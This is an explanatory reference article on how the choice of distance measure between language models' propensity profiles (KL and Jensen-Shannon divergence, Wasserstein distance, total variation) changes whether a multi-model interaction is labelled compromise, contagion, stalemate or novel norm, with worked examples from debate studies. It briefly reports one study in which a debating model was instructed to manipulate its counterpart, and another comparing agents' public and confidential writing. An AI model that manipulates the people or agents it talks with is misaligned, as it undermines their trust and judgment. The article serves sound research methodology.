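# How the choice of distance measure between AI propensity profiles changes outcome labels

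## How two model profiles become an outcome label

Large language models of similar skill may differ in what they tend to do, such as how readily they take a risk, how often they agree with a user, or how willing they are to answer a question outside their knowledge. Developers now put models to work in pairs and groups, where one model's output becomes part of another's input, and this may change how both behave. Researchers who study these interactions can label the outcome as a compromise, contagion (one model's values spread to the other), a stalemate (neither gave way), or a novel norm (the pair settled on something that neither started with).

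Assigning an outcome label of this kind requires recording each model's behavior before and after the interaction and computing how far apart the records are. There are many ways to compute this distance, and two of them can lead to different labels for the same records.

### Propensities and the three forms of a profile

"Propensity" is the technical name for a behavioral tendency. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) supplies rubrics and test questions for 28 propensities, and informally distinguishes what a subject tends to do (its propensities) from what it can do (its capabilities). *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as "systematic tendencies in model behaviour", including biases, stylistic preferences and personality-like traits.

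Propensities also differ formally from capabilities. In the standard statistical model, more capability never lowers the chance of success on a task, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value ($15, against $10 and $5), and a model can miss it by being too timid or too reckless. Neither end of a propensity scale is therefore better in general. A shift along the scale may or may not be an improvement, and comparing two models means measuring how far apart they are.

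A propensity profile is a record of one model's propensities. It can take three forms, one of which is a distribution over answers. In *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) gave 25 models short everyday scenarios with two possible actions, one expressing a trait such as empathy and one suppressing it. They then compared the distribution of each model's responses with the choices of ten people per scenario. Where the people split almost evenly, the models still favored one action with high confidence. A record of each model's most frequent answer would have missed this because it leaves out how the answers were spread.

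Researchers already make a choice when they decide how much of the distribution to keep. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) reads a model's opinion from the probabilities it gives to the five points of an agreement scale, from −2 to +2, and reduces them to an average and a measure of spread. In a hypothetical case, one model always answers 0, while another answers −2 half the time and +2 the other half. The two models have the same average even though their distributions do not overlap.

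The score vector is more compact, with one number per propensity in a fixed order. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimated such scores for twelve models on four scales marked from −3 to +3. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored −0.76 on preferring red to blue, −1.34 on risk aversion, −0.22 on extraversion and −0.55 on ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one does not know about. Meta's Llama 3.2 scored 1.28, −2.79, 0.59 and −0.57, in the same order. The two models are almost level on the last scale and far apart on the first two, so the distance between them depends heavily on the weight given to each scale.

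When responses are free text, a model's profile can be the set of their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, built so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. Such a profile can capture changes that a record of stated positions leaves out. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) describes a debate in which one agent refused to endorse a climate position at all five turns and the other endorsed it every time. Although neither agent changed its stance, the emotional tone of their replies varied, and so did how closely their public and confidential writing matched in meaning.

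None of these forms determines which behavior to record. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models often described themselves as low in impulsiveness on questionnaires but leaned towards impulsive advice in the scenarios. A model's profile may therefore differ greatly depending on whether it is built from self-descriptions or conduct, and no distance measure can correct for that difference.

### Measuring before and after

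In the experiment, a researcher measures models A and B separately, lets them interact, and measures both again. This yields profiles $A_0$ and $B_0$ from before the interaction and $A_1$ and $B_1$ from after it.

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, ran a version of this with a foraging game. An agent picks one of nine locations along a line, and locations further along offer a larger reward but a higher risk of capture. Each agent played 120 rounds alone and then 60 with a partner, where the midpoint of their two choices determined the outcome for both. All 800 agents were copies of Llama-3.3-70B, prompted to be risk-averse, neutral or risk-seeking. In pairs, the cautious agents took more risk than they had alone, and the bold ones took less. The cautious agents shifted more, whereas the bold players shifted more among the 764 people who had played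 the same game.

In this study, the second measurement took place during the pairing, so it captures behavior alongside a partner. Detecting a lasting change would require another solo phase. People and agents also reached similar end points through different processes. People adjusted more when their behavior was further from their partner's, and they responded to the partner's last step. The agents reacted only weakly to the distance and showed no detectable reciprocity. Four profiles, two from before the pairing and two from during it, are not enough to distinguish these processes.

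*To Manipulate or Not* (Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil, 2026) follows the outline more closely. The researchers ran 480 debates of 20 rounds about the causes of climate change, using GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in every combination of two roles. The Opponent received a stance to argue and, in half the debates, an instruction to manipulate its counterpart, while the Discussant received neither. Both rated the issue from 0 to 6 before the debate, after each round and at the end. The researchers also inferred a running position for each role from whether it accepted or rejected the other's arguments. This inferred position matched the explicit rating exactly in only about a third of turns and differed from it by roughly one and a half points on average, so a label computed from one may not hold for the other.

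The outcome can also depend on whether the starting profile describes the model's default behavior or its behavior after it has received a role.

### A working rule for the four labels

A brief search of research on interacting language models found no study that defines all four labels by a common rule. The search did not cover the older literature on social influence among people, which may contain such a study.

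The closest precedent for such a label is a three-way classification by Das, Leduc and Guha (2026) in *Conditional Endorsement*. They simulated 1,533 conversations between agents modeled on Canadian survey respondents who had rated a government AI policy in opposite ways, and classed each pair as converging, maintaining its disagreement or becoming more polarized. These categories describe the gap between the agents but don't show which agent moved. They also depended on the text classifier used. The agents gave no new ratings, so the researchers used classifiers to estimate them from the first and last turns. One classifier judged support for the policy unchanged in 98.4% of individual trajectories, and another in 86.2%.

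Siahkamari and colleagues count a debate as converging if the final gap is at all smaller than the initial one, and they report separately how far each side shifted. Okada and colleagues treat compromise as each member's movement towards its partner.

The rule below combines such pieces. The rule and its cut-offs are this reference's own, chosen for illustration, and other cut-offs would be just as defensible. Write $d$ for whatever distance measure is in use and $M$ for the average of the two final profiles, which serves as the end point of the interaction. The rule needs three quantities:

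$$\text{remaining gap} = \frac{d(A_1,B_1)}{d(A_0,B_0)}$$

$$\text{detour ratio} = \frac{d(A_0,M)+d(M,B_0)}{d(A_0,B_0)}$$

$$\text{A's share of movement} = \frac{d(A_0,A_1)}{d(A_0,A_1)+d(B_0,B_1)}$$

The remaining gap is the fraction of the original disagreement that survives. The detour ratio compares the journey from one starting profile to the other by way of the end point with the direct journey. It is close to 1 when the end point lies between the two starts and grows as the end point moves away from them. The share of movement credits each model with its part of the total change. The tests apply in this order:

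1. A remaining gap above 0.8 is a stalemate.
2. Failing that, a detour ratio above 1.25 is a novel norm.
3. Failing that, if one model has 75% or more of the movement, the outcome is contagion.
4. Anything else is a compromise.

The rule requires some disagreement at the start, because an initial gap of zero would make the denominator zero. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026), a study of how two copies of a model with opposing personas come to agree, also restricts its results to conversations that begin in disagreement. The average $M$ is easy to compute for score vectors and distributions, but for sets of embedded responses, one must also choose whether to pool the two sets or average their centers.

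### One scale, four outcomes

Suppose each profile is a single number, model A starts at 0 and model B at 10, and distance is the difference between two numbers. The outcomes below are hypothetical.

| A and B end at | Remaining gap | Detour ratio | Larger share of movement | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0 | (5 + 5) / 10 = 1 | 50% each | Compromise |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | (1 + 9) / 10 = 1 | B, 90% | Contagion |
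| 14 and 14 | 0 | (14 + 4) / 10 = 1.8 | A, 78% | Novel norm |
| 0 and 10 | 1 | not needed | no movement | Stalemate |

The third row shows why the order of the tests matters. At 14, model A has moved 14 points and model B has moved 4, so A accounts for 78% of the movement. If the shares were tested first, the outcome would be labeled as B converting A, even though B ended up well away from where it began.

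The cut-offs divide the line into zones. If both models finish at the same point, the outcome is a compromise between 2.5 and 7.5, contagion from there out to −1.25 or 11.25, and a novel norm beyond those limits. Two models that both finish at 11 therefore count as contagion, because the rule tolerates a slight overshoot. A novel norm cannot occur on a scale that stops at 0 and 10, because the models cannot move outside their starting positions, though with several dimensions they usually can.

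The rule can be applied to the averages that Siahkamari and colleagues published. The researchers assign none of these labels themselves, and an average over 120 debates may describe few of them individually. When GPT-6 Luna played both roles, the mean gap fell from 1.47 points to 0.21, or 14% of its original size. The Discussant's rating dropped by 0.11 and the Opponent's rose by 1.23, so the Opponent accounted for 92% of the net movement. Under the rule, this is contagion from the Discussant, which had no assigned position, to the Opponent, which had one to argue.

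When Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite played both roles, the mean gap fell from 1.85 to 1.60. That leaves 0.86 of the initial gap, which counts as a stalemate under the working rule, even though 59.2% of those debates converged by the study's own criterion. With a cut-off of 0.9 instead of 0.8, the pair would have moved on to the next test. In the mixed pairings the gap grew, from 2.20 to 3.03 with Luna as Discussant and from 1.63 to 2.33 with Gemini as Discussant. These also count as stalemates because the working rule has no separate label for polarization, although Das and colleagues have one.

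The all-Gemini debates also show why, before choosing a formula, one must decide whether to average the profiles across debates and then measure the shift, or measure each debate's shift and then average. The Discussant's average shift was −0.63 and the Opponent's +0.07, so the first method would give the Discussant 90% of the movement. But it lets shifts in opposite directions cancel. When the sizes of the shifts are averaged regardless of direction, the averages are 1.87 points for the Discussant and 1.68 for the Opponent, and the Discussant's share drops to 53%. Had the gap closed, the first method would have pointed to contagion and the second to compromise.

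### What a distance has to satisfy

Mathematicians call a distance a metric when it meets three conditions. It is symmetric: the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. It is zero only for identical profiles. And it obeys the triangle inequality, which holds that going from one profile to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly:

$$d(A,B) \le d(A,C) + d(C,B)$$

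The rule needs each of these conditions. If the distance is not symmetric, the remaining gap depends on which model the researcher lists first, and the share of movement depends on whether the researcher measures from start to end or from end to start. Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common way to compare two distributions, is not symmetric. If the distance can be zero for profiles that differ, a remaining gap of zero does not guarantee that the models agree. Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors, is zero for a mild profile and an extreme one that point the same way.

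The detour test depends on the triangle inequality, which keeps the detour ratio from falling below 1. A ratio of 1.25 means that the route through the end point is 25% longer than the direct route. Squared distance, which many statistical methods use, does not satisfy the triangle inequality. On the scale from 0 to 10, the direct squared distance is 100, but the two legs through 5 total 25 + 25 = 50, so the detour ratio is 0.5.

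Switching from straight-line to squared distance can change the label. In another constructed example, the profiles have two dimensions. Model A starts at (0, 0), model B starts at (10, 0), and both finish at (5, 5). They have met halfway on the first dimension and moved to a position on the second that neither held before. By straight-line distance, each model moves about 7.07, so the detour ratio is 1.41 and the outcome is a novel norm. By squared distance, the two movements add up to 50 + 50 = 100, which equals the direct value, so the ratio is 1. Because the models also share the movement equally, the outcome becomes a compromise.

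Satisfying the triangle inequality still doesn't guarantee that the test behaves well. For example, the square root of the ordinary difference between two numbers is a proper metric, and it ranks every pair of points as the ordinary difference does. But it makes the distances from 0 to 5 and from 5 to 10 about 2.24 each, and the direct distance from 0 to 10 about 3.16, so the detour ratio is again 1.41. The simplest compromise in the table, in which both models end at 5, is therefore labelled a novel norm. The stalemate test is also affected. When a gap shrinks from 10 to 7, 70% of the ordinary distance remains, but 84% of the square-root distance does, which is over the cut-off. Multiplying a distance by a constant leaves all three quantities unchanged because the constant cancels, but a nonlinear rescaling such as the square root can change them.

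### Models that trade places

The working rule can mislabel models that swap positions, whichever distance measure is used. If A moves from 0 to 10 and B moves from 10 to 0, the gap between them is as wide as before, so the remaining gap is 1 and the label is stalemate, even though each model has adopted the other's starting position. A partial exchange can also be mislabeled. If A ends at 8 and B at 1, the remaining gap is 0.7, the average of 4.5 lies between the starts and the movement is nearly even, so the label is compromise, even though the models have passed each other. Measuring how far each model moved from its own start distinguishes a full swap, where each moves 10 points, from a true stalemate, where neither moves. Identifying a partial exchange also requires checking which model ended up on which side.

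## Debates over moral verdicts: KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence on unordered answers

A model that assigns blame in a quarrel picks a verdict from a list with no natural order. The model's profile is a distribution giving the share of cases in which it picks each verdict, and the distance between two profiles has to be measured by comparing those shares.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, collected verdicts of this kind before and after debate. They used posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit community where people describe a personal conflict and commenters decide who was at fault. Of 3,272 posts from early 2025, they kept the 1,000 that had divided commenters most. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, called GPT, Claude and Gemini below.

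In the synchronous debates, two models first judged a post independently, so their round-one verdicts give the starting profiles. If they disagreed, each received the other's verdict and explanation and judged again, for up to four rounds. The models were told that consensus was desirable but that reaching the correct verdict mattered more. The table shows the starting profiles for GPT and Claude from their debates with each other, and for Gemini from its debates with Claude.

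| First-round verdict | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other party at fault | 78.8% | 55.6% | 51.9% |
| Poster at fault | 3.8% | 11.4% | 33.1% |
| Both at fault | 8.8% | 21.4% | 7.4% |
| Neither at fault | 8.3% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| More information needed | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

Sachdeva and van Nuenen call these models outdated because newer ones reason before they answer. Current systems may have different rates, but labeling those rates is still difficult.

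### What the changed verdicts suggest

The study reports how often each model changed its first-round verdict and how often a pair still disagreed at the end. The labels in the last column come from the working rule without its detour test, not from the study.

| Pair | Disagreed in round one | Never agreed | Changed their verdict | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 33.9% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% | Contagion |
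| GPT and Gemini | 46.4% | 17.4% | Gemini 41.2%, GPT 0.6% | Contagion |
| Claude and Gemini | 47% or 50% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | Compromise |

(The published shares for Claude and Gemini add up to 103%, which leaves two possible values for their initial disagreement. The label is the same for both.)

Claude and GPT disagreed on 339 dilemmas at the start and 94 at the end, so 28% of the initial disagreement remained. Claude made 90% of the changes. GPT changed its verdict in only 31 debates, so Claude adopted GPT's original verdict in at least 214 of the 245 disagreements that ended in consensus. This is about as clear as evidence of contagion from counts can be, and it makes a novel norm unlikely.

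The compromise between Claude and Gemini is harder to interpret. No verdict lies halfway between two others on an unordered list, so neither model can move partway toward the other on a single dilemma. An even split of the changes may mean that Claude adopted Gemini's verdict on some posts and Gemini adopted Claude's on others. But both models changed their verdict in at least 174 of these debates, and they may have settled on one that neither had started with. If one model blamed the poster, the second blamed the other party, and both ended at "both at fault", a measure that treats all verdicts as equally far apart would classify the result as a novel norm, though most people would probably call it a compromise. Classifying it as a compromise would require a measure that accounts for which verdicts are close to each other, as Wasserstein distance does for ordered answers.

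A single label for Claude and GPT as a pair also covers debates that had other outcomes. The two never agreed on 94 dilemmas, more than a quarter of those on which they initially disagreed, and these debates ended in stalemate.

Verdicts can also change without the partner's influence. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o and selected the questions on which the copies disagreed. They then asked each copy again, either with no information about the others or with the others' answers. With no information, 37% of the answers changed. Of the answers that stayed the same in that control, 29% switched to another copy's answer when the others' answers were shown. Across models, the rate of change with no information ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

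Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran no such control inside their debates, so an unknown part of Claude's 28.2% could come from Claude simply reconsidering. The direction of the changes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT blamed the other party in nearly four out of five posts. A fresh answer from Claude would often have matched GPT's even if Claude had ignored the debate.

The same models produced a different pattern in the round-robin version, where the second model read the first model's verdict before giving its own. When Claude went first, nearly 90% of its debates with GPT ended in round one, compared with 40% when GPT went first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that each matching verdict earlier in the same round multiplied GPT's odds of choosing that verdict by 9.2, and Claude's by 1.03. Contagion had run from GPT to Claude, but now ran more from Claude to GPT. Counting verdict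 changes from round one would miss this, because the models already agree by the end of that round without either having changed its verdict, so the second speaker's starting profile has to come from a separate run.

Newer models may change their answers less during debate, leaving less movement to apportion. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) ran debates on 50 political and social opinion questions with three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Depending on the setup, 92.2% to 96.6% of final answers matched the initial ones. These percentages include members who agreed from the outset, so they don't measure the remaining gap. But declared agreement was strong in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones, so a label based on what the models say about each other would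 have reflected the instructions.

### The values behind the verdicts

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also recorded the reasons the models gave. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, tagged each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or honest communication. To compare two sets of tags, $V_1$ and $V_2$, the researchers used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of values in both sets by the number in at least one:

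$$J(V_1,V_2)=\frac{|V_1\cap V_2|}{|V_1\cup V_2|}$$

Two sets of five values that share three contain seven different values in total, so their similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. If they share four, it is 4/6, or 0.67.

Claude and GPT each took up values from the other. The study counts a value as inherited if a model changes its verdict and then cites a value that its opponent had cited in round one and it had not. Claude often inherited values of personal liberty from GPT, while GPT most often inherited empathy and understanding. Labeling the outcome by values might therefore give compromise, whereas labeling it by verdicts gave contagion. The evidence that GPT inherited values is thin, though, because inheritance requires a changed verdict and GPT changed only 31 verdicts in its synchronous debates with Claude.

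The size of the shift is also a problem. In debates where Claude and GPT began in disagreement and reached consensus, the average similarity of their values rose from 0.345 to 0.453. As a distance (1 minus similarity), the gap fell from 0.655 to 0.547. The working rule would label this a stalemate because 84% of the gap remains, even though the models agreed on the verdict in every one of these debates.

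But a similarity of 1 was not achievable in practice. When Gemini 2.5 Flash tagged the same explanations twice, the average similarity between its tags was only 0.64. Its tags had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.55 with those of a human annotator and two other models, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. The debating models scored roughly 0.4 to 0.5 against each other when they agreed on a verdict, so they were closer to the practical maximum than a comparison with 1 implies. If 0.64 counts as full agreement, the distance between Claude and GPT fell from 0.295 to 0.187. About 63% of the gap then remains, which moves the result across the cut-off, so it no longer counts as a stalemate. This correction is crude, since the classifier may err differently on two texts than on one text read twice.

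Sachdeva and van Nuenen also tried a version of the measure that gives half credit for different values from the same family. This version raised both averages by less than 0.03 and would leave the uncorrected gap at 84%.

### KL divergence depends on the direction

For the verdicts themselves, a count of changes ignores how likely each answer was, whereas Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same answers, it is

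$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

For each answer $i$, the logarithm measures how far $Q$ understates or overstates the answer's probability under $P$. The formula averages these errors, weighting each by that probability under $P$. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as $Q$ becomes a worse predictor of draws from $P$. Because the weights come only from $P$, swapping the two distributions usually changes the result.

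This can decide a label. Suppose that there are only two possible verdicts, and that two hypothetical models have these profiles:

- Model A starts at (0.99, 0.01).
- Model B starts at (0.5, 0.5).
- Both end at (0.75, 0.25).

Starting profiles as lopsided as A's do occur. Qian found that once a model had stated its answer, the probability of that option stayed close to 100%.

Measured from old to new, with the old profile as $P$, A's movement is

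$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.75}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.25}\approx 0.243$$

B's movement is 0.144, so A has 63% of the total and the outcome is a compromise. Measured from new to old, A's movement becomes

$$0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.99}+0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.01}\approx 0.597$$

B's is now 0.131. A's share rises to 82%, and the label becomes contagion from B to A.

The difference comes from the second verdict, whose probability in A's profile rose from 1% to 25%. The logarithm of this 25-fold increase is large in both formulas, but the divergence from old to new multiplies it by the old probability of 1%, so the increase hardly counts, while the divergence from new to old multiplies it by 25%.

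Either direction of KL divergence is defensible. KL divergence from old to new measures how badly the later profile would predict the earlier behavior, and from new to old it measures how badly the earlier profile would predict the later behavior. Researchers need to print the formula because phrases like "from old to new" are ambiguous. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares the principles models claim to follow with those their choices reveal, describes its divergence as running "from the stated to the revealed distribution", but its formula takes the weights from the revealed distribution. Under the convention used here, that wording would mean the weights come from the stated distribution.

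The direction of KL divergence also affects the stalemate test. Suppose B stays at (0.5, 0.5) while A moves three percentage points towards it, from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.96, 0.04). With A's profile as $P$, 82% of the original gap remains and the outcome is a stalemate. With B's profile as $P$, 58% remains and, because only A moved, the outcome is contagion.

Like squared distance, KL does not obey the triangle inequality, so the working rule cannot use its detour test with it. Adding KL in both directions makes the measure symmetric, but the sum still violates the inequality. *Turning K-L divergence into a metric* gives an example of three yes-or-no distributions with probabilities of "yes" of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The symmetrized KL from the first to the last is 0.270, but the two steps through the middle one add up to only 0.135. In the example with models A and B, the detour ratio under KL is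 0.59 in one direction and 0.46 in the other. The cut-off of 1.25 has no clear meaning for KL, so a rule that uses KL cannot reliably detect a novel norm.

### Verdicts that never occur

Another problem with KL is that it becomes infinite when $P$ gives an answer some probability and $Q$ gives it none, because the formula then divides by zero. This happens easily with rare verdicts. Claude asked for more information about one post in a thousand, and a second run of the same size could well contain no such request.

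The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small constant to every answer's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Researchers use very different constants. *Alignment Revisited* adds 0.001 to the probabilities in the denominator, without rescaling. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) adds 0.00000001 to every probability in both distributions.

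The smoothing constant can determine the outcome label. In another constructed case, A starts at (1, 0), B starts at (0.5, 0.5), and both end at (0.95, 0.05), so A moves five percentage points and B moves 45. KL from the new profile to the old is infinite for A until the profiles are smoothed. With a constant of 0.001, B accounts for 76% of the total movement, so the outcome is labeled contagion from A to B. With a constant of 0.00000001, A's measured movement grows almost fivefold, B's share drops to 41%, and the label becomes compromise. A smaller constant makes the formerly impossible answer look more surprising when it appears, even though it may seem like the more cautious choice.

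Smoothing can also be done by adding to the counts. *An audio-to-analysis pipeline with certified transcription for information-theoretic profiling* (2026), a study of piano music, adds 0.5 to each category's count and describes this as introducing less bias than adding 1. The effect depends on the sample size. With five possible verdicts, one that never appears receives a probability of about 0.05% in a sample of 1,000 answers, but 4% in a sample of ten. Two models with identical raw shares would therefore have slightly different smoothed profiles if one gave more answers than the other.

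### Jensen-Shannon divergence and its square root

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, $R=\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,R)+\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R)$$

Any answer that occurs in either distribution has some probability in $R$, so the calculation never divides by zero. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ leaves the result unchanged. The result cannot exceed $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) with natural logarithms, or 1 with base-2 logarithms. The base does not affect the label, but raw values from two studies can be compared directly only if both use the same base.

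Researchers who compare models' answers often choose JS for these reasons. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) used it to compare simulated survey answers with those of American voters, because KL becomes infinite if the model never gives an answer that some people chose. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) used JS for next-word probabilities, where the first part of a film title may be likely for one user and almost impossible for another.

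The square root of JS divergence, called the JS distance, is a metric, unlike the divergence itself. *A new metric for probability distributions* (Endres and Schindelin, 2003) introduced a closely related measure. The table returns to the first constructed example, in which A moves from (0.99, 0.01), and B from (0.5, 0.5), to (0.75, 0.25). It also includes total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes alongside JS divergence for comparing models' responses.

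| Measure | A's movement | B's movement | A's share | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, old to new | 0.243 | 0.144 | 63% | Compromise |
| KL, new to old | 0.597 | 0.131 | 82% | Contagion |
| JS divergence | 0.077 | 0.034 | 70% | Compromise |
| JS distance | 0.278 | 0.184 | 60% | Compromise |
| Total variation | 0.240 | 0.250 | 49% | Compromise |

The detour ratio by JS distance is 1.05, so the end point counts as lying between the two starts. Only one of the five measures gives the label "contagion". By total variation, B moved slightly more than A. By the other four measures, A accounts for most of the movement, because they give extra weight to changes near 0% and 100%. Whether a rise from 1% to 25% is a bigger change than a fall from 50% to 25% depends on what the verdict means. The rise is probably bigger if a model should practically never give that verdict.

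JS distance and JS divergence give the same label here, but they can disagree. If A moves twice as far as B by JS distance, A has 67% of the movement and the outcome is a compromise. JS divergence is the square of JS distance, so the ratio becomes 4 to 1, A's share rises to 80%, and the outcome is contagion. The label changes in this way whenever one model has between about 63% and 75% of the movement by distance. This happens in the smoothing example above, where B's share is 74% by JS distance and 89% by JS divergence. Neither measure needs smoothing there.

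Switching between JS distance and JS divergence also shifts the stalemate test, as taking the square root of an ordinary difference did. A remaining gap of 85% by JS distance is only 72% by JS divergence.

Jensen-Shannon divergence and Jensen-Shannon distance are easy to confuse in practice. The Jensen-Shannon function in the Python library SciPy returns the distance, while a user report on GitHub describes another package that returns the divergence under the name "distance". Two teams could therefore analyze the same debates, both report a "Jensen-Shannon distance", and assign different labels.

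### Pooling the answers before or after

All of these formulas compare distributions. To apply them to a set of 1,000 verdicts, one can either pool the verdicts into overall shares and compare the shares once, or compare the models on each dilemma and average the results. With a single verdict per dilemma, the base-2 JS distance is 0 if the verdicts match and 1 if they differ, so the average is the proportion of dilemmas on which the models disagree. The earlier table of changed verdicts uses this measure.

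Pooling verdicts across dilemmas can hide any amount of disagreement. Suppose that model A blames the poster in dilemmas 1 to 50 and the other party in dilemmas 51 to 100, and that model B does the reverse. Both have overall shares of 50% and 50%, so every measure in this section puts their pooled distance at zero, even though they disagree on every dilemma. If A then adopts all of B's verdicts, the dilemma-by-dilemma comparison labels the outcome contagion, with A moving all the way to B. In the pooled comparison, there was no initial gap and neither model's shares changed, so the working rule cannot be applied.

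The real models show a milder form of this. The distances below use natural logarithms and the first-round shares that Sachdeva and van Nuenen published for each pairing.

| Pair | Pooled JS distance | Pooled total variation | Dilemmas with different verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 0.19 | 0.23 | 33.9% |
| GPT and Gemini | 0.30 | 0.34 | 46.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.19 | 0.19 | 47% or 50% |

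Claude and Gemini are the closest pair by pooled total variation, and about as close as Claude and GPT by JS distance. But they disagree more than any other pair on individual dilemmas.

The debates between Claude and Gemini may also deserve different labels depending on the method. Each model changed its verdict on about a third of the dilemmas, which suggests a compromise. But Sachdeva and van Nuenen report that the pair's final shares of "poster at fault" and "both at fault" stayed near Claude's starting shares, so Gemini accounted for most of the pooled movement on those two verdicts. This is because Claude's most common changes went in both directions between "other party at fault" and "both at fault", and so partly cancel in the pooled shares. Gemini's two most common changes both led away from "poster at fault", so they add up. The study doesn't give exact final shares, so each model's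 exact share of the pooled movement is unknown.

Pooled shares also don't show how much a model's individual verdicts change without a debate. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had GPT judge all the posts again on its own. Its overall shares barely moved, with a total variation of 0.02 from those it gave before debating Claude, but about 14% of the individual verdicts were different. The solo prompt was worded differently, which may account for some of this. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports a similar contrast in its tests of how well models simulate people's survey answers. With its best prompt, the JS divergence between the simulated and human distributions was only 0.011 to 0.023, though the models predicted individual people's answers poorly.

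Which comparison to use depends on what the label is supposed to describe. Pooled shares are enough to show whether a model has become harsher or more lenient overall, but checking whether it has adopted another model's judgments requires comparing their verdicts on each dilemma. One verdict per dilemma is limited evidence for this because it cannot separate a firm view from a near coin toss. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once to limit costs, and they warn that individual dilemmas might turn out differently on a second run. Repeating each question many times would give a distribution for every dilemma, and JS distance could then detect a partial shift that doesn't change the most likely verdict.

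## Opinion surveys: Wasserstein distance on ordered answers

Many survey questions offer answers that run in order, such as from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". A model that shifts from one end of the list to the neighboring answer has changed less than one that shifts to the far end. KL and JS divergence don't reflect this difference because they compare probabilities answer by answer, so reordering the answers leaves the result unchanged. Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far along the list the probability has to move.

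The survey studies below compare language models with groups of people, not with each other before and after an interaction. Their formulas work for any two distributions over the same answers, so the working rule can still use them. All the outcome labels in this section are made up as illustrations.

### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) makes the case for Wasserstein distance that later studies still cite. It introduces OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls, and compares the answers of nine models with those of the American public and of 60 demographic groups. Suppose everyone in a poll answers "a great deal", while one model puts all its probability on "a fair amount" and another puts all of it on "not at all". The first model's answer is close to the public's and the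 second's is the opposite, but both models are equally far from the public under KL divergence and total variation.

Wasserstein distance requires a position for every answer, so Santurkar and colleagues numbered the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on. They left out refusals, which they compared separately. If the last option was a hedge such as "about the same", they placed it at the mean of the other positions. They divided each distance by the largest possible one, the number of answers minus one, so that they could average questions with different numbers of answers.

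In the same year, Esin Durmus, the second author of that paper, led a study of opinion across many countries that introduced the GlobalOpinionQA dataset and used a Jensen-Shannon (JS) measure instead. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) uses both measures and explains that the JS measure requires no assumption about the order of the answers and can keep refusals in the distribution.

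Later researchers describe the GlobalOpinionQA measure inconsistently. Merzlyakova and colleagues call it the JS distance, as does Yang (2025) in *Reward Model Perspectives*. But *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) calls it the JS divergence. The distance and the divergence can give different labels.

### What researchers use now

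The models in those two studies are several generations old, but researchers still disagree about which measure to use. Some use Wasserstein distance throughout, as Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) did for 144 World Values Survey questions in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, on the grounds that the order of the options matters. GPT-5 had the highest average alignment with the surveyed countries, at 0.862 out of 1. Others use measures that ignore order. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) applies JS divergence to every question in its security surveys for which it has full answer distributions, including those with agreement scales.

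A third approach is to choose the measure based on whether the answers have an order. Yang studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and used Wasserstein distance for 493 ordered questions from OpinionQA and JS distance for a dataset whose answers have no order. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) makes the same division between ordered attributes, such as age or income, and unordered ones, such as gender. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) also uses Wasserstein distance for ordered questions but uses total variation for the rest.

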